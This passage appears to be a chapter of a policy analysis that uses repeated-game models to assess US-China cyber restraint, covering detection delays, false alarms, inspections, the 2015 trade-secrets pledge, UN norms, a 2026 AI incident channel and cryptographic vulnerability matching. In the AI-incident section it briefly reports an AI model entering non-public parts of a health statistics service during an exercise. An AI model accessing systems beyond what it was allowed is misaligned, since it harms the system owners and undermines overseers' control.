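The top of the fraction is what a state gains from one round of cheating. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount it loses in each round after the understanding collapses.

In the stockpiling game between two evenly matched rivals, with a social cost (δ) of 0.2 and a rediscovery rate of 0.5, a state that stockpiles alone gets 0.20 (T). Both states get 0 if both report their flaws (R) and −0.20 if both stockpile (P). For restraint to hold, w must therefore be at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. A government that cares about next year half as much as this year would keep to the agreement.

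The required w falls as open flaws do more harm, because a return to stockpiling then hurts more. It rises when rivals rarely find the same flaws. With a rediscovery rate of 0.1 and δ still at 0.2, w must be at least 0.64.

### Cheating that stays hidden

This calculation assumes that the rival notices at once. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them and retaliation starts k rounds later. The condition becomes

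w^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, restraint holds only if w^k is at least 0.5, where k is the number of rounds before cheating comes to light. So w must be at least 0.84 if cheating comes to light after four rounds, and at least 0.94 if it takes 12. The table gives the minimum w for three levels of harm.

| Harm from open flaws (δ) | Rival notices after 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds |
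|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Put another way, the middle row requires a state to care at least half as much about the time when cheating is discovered as about today. If a round is a year and w is 0.9, cheating must be discovered within six years. Volt Typhoon hid in some American networks for at least five years, so two patient governments might just manage to maintain restraint. But if there is also a 15 per cent chance each year that the understanding collapses for an unrelated reason, such as a war or an election, w falls to about 0.77 and cheating must be discovered within two years.

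The delay k before a rival detects cheating varies widely with the kind of cheating. A blackout is obvious within minutes, although working out who caused it takes longer. Hidden access can go undetected for years. A rival may never learn about a secret stockpile, and if k has no limit, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

### False alarms

Governments also make the opposite mistake and see cheating where there is none. *Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) describes Solar Sunrise, an investigation into a break-in at American government computers during the Clinton presidency. Officials suspected Iraq for several days, but the intruders were teenagers. Sometimes a third party causes the mistake on purpose. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues in their code that pointed to North Korea.

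An understanding that ends permanently the first time either side thinks the other has cheated will not last long under these conditions. If each side has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the understanding has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving ten years.

A milder rule is tit for tat, in which a state does whatever its rival appeared to do in the previous round. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it handles errors badly. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has armed. A arms in the next round, then stops in the following round, just as B arms in response. A responds in turn, and the two alternate. If A or B then has a second false alarm, both arm at once. Each now sees the other arming, and neither ever stops.

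A forgiving state does not retaliate after every alarm. If both states retaliate after only three alarms in four, and the false alarm rate is still 5 per cent, each holds back in 87 per cent of rounds over the long run. The average result is about −0.015 a round, compared with −0.20 when both end up arming permanently.

A state can forgive too much, however. A state gains 0.20 by cheating once, and loses 0.30 when its rival retaliates if it has resumed restraint by then. If the rival leaves more than a third of alarms unanswered, the expected loss falls below 0.20 and occasional cheating becomes worthwhile. *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1992) reports a similar figure with different payoffs. In its simulations of competing, error-prone strategies, the eventual winner forgave about one defection in three.

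### Inspections that show too much

Inspectors can expose cheating sooner, but they also learn things that would help their government attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. An agreement needs enough openness to prove that each side is complying, but not so much that either side becomes easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

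Coe and Vaynman examine three cases, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but would not let UN inspectors see enough to prove it. Full access would have shown its enemies how Saddam Hussein's security forces worked and where to find them. Newspapers later reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the forces' buildings. The other two cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

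The repeated game can include this trade-off by assuming that inspection lowers each state's payoff by c in every round, because it shows the rival ways into its systems. If inspectors catch cheating within one round, the condition for restraint becomes w ≥ 0.20/(0.40 − c). When c is 0.1, w must be at least 0.67, well below the 0.94 that two rivals need when cheating stays hidden for 12 rounds. When c is above about 0.19, restraint is easier to sustain without inspectors. If c reaches 0.2, inspection cancels the entire gain from restraint, and no agreement is possible.

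For exploits, c is likely to be very high. Inspectors who read the NSA's list of unreported flaws could have every one fixed within weeks, or pass the list to their own hackers. Inspectors checking that a Chinese unit had no access to American water systems would need to see the unit's computers, and so would learn which other systems it had broken into. A promise not to put hidden access in a rival's power grid is a partial exception, because the rival can search its own grid without asking permission or uncovering the other state's unrelated operations. The rival may still miss the access or blame the wrong state.

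### Tools with two uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states manage to limit some technologies with civilian uses and not others. Nearly every technology has civilian uses, so those uses alone can't be what prevents limits. The paper classifies technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy.

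Vaynman and Volpe expect few arms control agreements on technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses look alike, and they found that pattern in a data set of modern weapons technologies. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to find a violation. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement, including commercial and military secrets. States can cope with either problem alone. Observers could check a limit on battleships from a distance, even though many countries had shipyards, because battleships look different from civilian ships.

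Cyber tools have both problems. The testers that companies hire to break into their own networks use the same programs as criminals and spies. Attackers adopted the security-testing program Artex, for example. The computers and networks that run these tools are in every ministry, bank and university.

An agreement that bans certain effects avoids much of the difficulty of telling weapons from defensive tools. A program that scans a hospital's network might be a weapon or a safety check, but a program that shuts down the hospital is not a safety check. States should therefore probably find it easier to agree on what they won't do to each other than on what they won't own, and their agreements so far follow that pattern.

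### The promise about company secrets

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. The two governments also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline for problems that arose.

In *Red Line Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) tracked break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. The number of break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. On its face, this is one of the best results of any cyber agreement.

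But the fall in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so it may have other causes. Security companies and American prosecutors had begun to name individual Chinese officers, which embarrassed Beijing. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, and some military hackers had been stealing secrets for private customers. The work may also have moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful, so that outsiders saw fewer intrusions even though the actual number had not fallen. The security company CrowdStrike reported that Chinese-linked hackers had tried to get into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the promise, starting the day after the leaders announced it.

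In November 2018 Rob Joyce, then an adviser at the NSA, said that China was well outside the 2015 agreement, though he thought it was still stealing less than before. The next month American prosecutors charged two men who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The men had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them reached customers in at least a dozen countries. Prosecutors dated the campaign from about 2014, so it had apparently continued despite the agreement.

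The repeated game helps explain why the promise was fragile. A company can discover that someone copied its designs, but the theft breaks the agreement only if the thief's government meant to help a competitor, and proof of that may not come until a rival product appears years later. China also came to have less to lose by cheating. It had agreed partly to avoid American sanctions, but in 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on much of China's trade anyway, partly over the theft of technology. The campaign against the management companies was already under way by then, so the tariffs can explain only why it continued.

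### Eleven norms and a permanent forum

The same year, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks, and it should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly.

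On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The same day, Russian-backed hackers breached them by cutting off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, in the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack. Russia denied responsibility, and the norms are not binding, so it faced no formal penalty.

The norm on infrastructure also misses the most important case. It covers operations that damage infrastructure or impair its use, but an intruder waiting inside a power company has not yet done either. China could accept the norm, keep Volt Typhoon in place and claim to comply. The norm on reporting vulnerabilities is equally loose, because it sets no limit on how many a state may keep secret.

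All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. It meets regularly, has specialised groups and works by consensus, so one government can block any decision.

In a repeated game, the UN norms help by defining what counts as cheating, because two states can't punish breaches consistently if they disagree about what a breach is. The UN forum also gives them a reason to expect further rounds. But nobody at the UN is responsible for detecting violations, so violations stay hidden as long as they would without the forum.

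### Limits that nobody wrote down

States may restrain themselves without any agreement. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) examined 126 pairs of rival states. Only 20 pairs had attacked each other through computer networks, in 110 known incidents, most of which did little damage. Valeriano and Maness concluded that rivals were holding back, partly from fear of retaliation and of harming civilians.

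Rivals that lack skill or see nothing to gain would also leave a record like this. Some attacks never become public, and the data end before the attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the NotPetya outbreak. Even so, by most accounts, the United States and Russia each had access to parts of the other's infrastructure in the following decade. Neither has used it to cause a blackout in the other country, though both had the ability and, during the war in Ukraine, a motive.

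Schelling's work on bargaining without words helps explain which limits rivals settle on. In the Second World War, the armies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Schelling observed that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a simple limit, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much and where. "No blackouts" is similarly simple, but two rivals would struggle to settle on a moderate amount of hidden access without discussing it.

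In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that restraint depends on circumstances. In relative calm, cyber operations can relieve pressure because they give leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and Cyber Command instead disrupted computers that Iran used to control missile launches. In an acute crisis, however, each side has reasons to use its access before the other finds it, and an intrusion that both would have ignored a year earlier may look like the start of a war.

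If they are right, a calm record is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. It also does not show restraint in building cyberweapons. The unwritten limits apply to their use, and the number of states with cyber forces rose steeply over the same years.

### A channel for AI incidents

In the most recent attempt at mutual restraint, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American limits on chip exports, the subject that divides them most. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides also held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks.

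When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two leaders approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Together they make up the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry added that the two armed forces would, as soon as possible, sign a separate memorandum on preventing crises.

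The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". The next exchange is due "by" November in the American account and "in" November in the Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the larger problem that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain.

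On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

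When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed on one point, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he called an American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

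It is also unclear whether the understanding covers hacking. An AI agent that quietly breaks into a port's network has probably not taken a "major military action", even if the access would matter greatly in a war. Some experts want a narrower and more useful rule. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences.

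The channel's most likely benefit is fewer false alarms. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the computers had been Chinese, Beijing might have suspected the NSA, and a prompt explanation could have helped. In the forgiving version of the repeated game, each state would hold back in 97 per cent of rounds instead of 87 per cent if a channel cut the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent.

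That benefit depends on each side believing the other's explanation. A government that had ordered an intrusion could use the channel to blame a runaway model. The two governments also have not settled whether it would count as an incident involving one of China's models if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese open-weight model to attack a hospital in Ohio.

An older channel shows both the use and the limits of such links. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock. People often suggest them as a model for AI (Al-Sayed, 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*). In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the link between the centers for cyber incidents too. Shortly before the 2016 election, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia not to interfere further. The Russians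 received and understood the message, but they had already published the emails they had stolen.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September summit as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Regular meetings raise w a little because they make the next round more certain. But neither government has agreed to build or keep fewer cyberweapons, so there is no limit for either to violate.

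### Banning tools or matching stockpiles

Burgers and Robinson argue that cyber arms control in the stricter sense, rules on developing, producing, stockpiling, spreading or using cyberweapons, cannot work. Anyone with an ordinary computer and an internet connection can develop a cyberweapon, and no country will give those up. Research on zero-days improves defences as well as attacks, so banning it would weaken security. A ban would also drive skilled people abroad. When the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, opponents printed the code in a book and on T-shirts, which travellers could carry through customs.

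Burgers and Robinson consider joint limits on cyberweapons no more promising than restraint by one state alone. An agreement works only if cheating is hard, and here it is easy because nobody can reliably trace a weapon to its maker. Each state would then do better to keep its own weapons while the others complied. The only people with the skill to check compliance work in the industry that the agreement would regulate. They add that cyberweapons have never shocked the public as poison gas did after the First World War, so governments face little moral pressure to give them up.

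Most of this is a persuasive case against banning tools, and it agrees with Vaynman and Volpe's account of dual-use technologies. It is a much weaker case against limiting the effects of attacks. Investigators usually can't tell who wrote a program before anyone uses it. But they have traced many of the largest attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya, within months, which is soon enough to matter to a state that cares about the future.

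Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRUST*, propose a shared system for comparing states' stockpiled vulnerabilities, which would require neither a ban on tools nor inspectors. Each state enters descriptions of its vulnerabilities, and the system reports only whether two states have submitted the same one. It uses multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several people compute a joint result without showing each other what they put in. Two people could use it to learn whether they share a birthday without either telling the other the date.

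The idea assumes that governments know an unreported flaw endangers their own computers, and that they are more willing to report a flaw that a rival also has, because its value as a weapon is then doubtful. Reinhold and colleagues designed the system for states that do not trust each other at all. Any member can check for matches at any time, without the others' consent or a neutral organisation in charge. No one can alter or withdraw an entry, and the system should remain secure even if every member but one is trying to cheat.

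In the stockpiling game, two even rivals with δ at 0.2 hold the same flaw in half of all cases, and each then loses 0.2 to crime without gaining an advantage. If they always reported the flaw when they found a match, they would avoid those losses without giving up any weapon that the other lacked. The average result of mutual stockpiling would improve from −0.20 to −0.10.

Matching makes the race milder, but a milder race is also a weaker punishment for a state that breaks a full agreement to report everything. An end to the race is therefore slightly harder to sustain. With P at −0.10, w must be at least 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, instead of 0.5.

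The system's practical weakness is that it finds a match only if two intelligence services describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. Reinhold and colleagues build each description from the class of the flaw, the affected product and the faulty function in its code. They concede that two different flaws can still get the same description, and that one flaw can get two different descriptions. If a false match led a state to report a flaw that only it had, it would lose a weapon and gain nothing in return.

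States could also misuse the system. A state that submitted thousands of guesses might learn which flaws its rival held. A state that discovered a genuine match might use its exploit at once, before the rival had the flaw fixed, because it would know the weapon wouldn't stay exclusive. Two spy agencies reading a third country's email through the same flaw might prefer to leave it open.

How much matching could achieve depends on the rediscovery rate, which AI could raise or lower. No government is known to have joined such a scheme, but Burgers and Robinson's objection about cheating applies less to it than to a treaty, because a state must submit something to benefit.

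### Which conditions cyberspace meets

For mutual restraint to hold, a state must also be able to punish a cheat without harming those that comply. This is easy between two rivals. But if a dozen states agree to report the software flaws they find and one cheats, a member that retaliates by stockpiling flaws again also endangers the ten that kept their word. Trade sanctions and criminal charges are better punishments in a large group because a government can aim them at one country.

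The table applies the conditions to four kinds of restraint between the United States and China. The first two rows are the least certain, because they depend on what governments want.

| Condition | No attacks on civilian infrastructure | No hidden access to infrastructure | No stockpiled flaws | No theft of company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer joint restraint to a race | Probably, outside a war | Doubtful | Unclear, but more likely as harm from crime rises | The United States does; China doubtful |
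| Both care enough about the future | Probably | Only if they find access within a few years | No, if cheating never comes to light | Not reliably after 2015 |
| Cheating comes to light quickly | Yes | No, it can take five years or more | No | Sometimes, but proof of purpose is slow |
| False alarms are rare or easy to explain | Partly; criminals and AI accidents can look like states | No, spying looks the same | No; a published exploit may not show who held it | Partly |
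| States can check without exposing secrets | Yes, the victim sees the damage | Partly, by searching their own networks | No, except perhaps by private matching | Yes, companies can investigate their own losses |
| States can punish only the cheat | Yes | Yes, by exposure or sanctions | Between two rivals only | Yes, by sanctions or prosecution |
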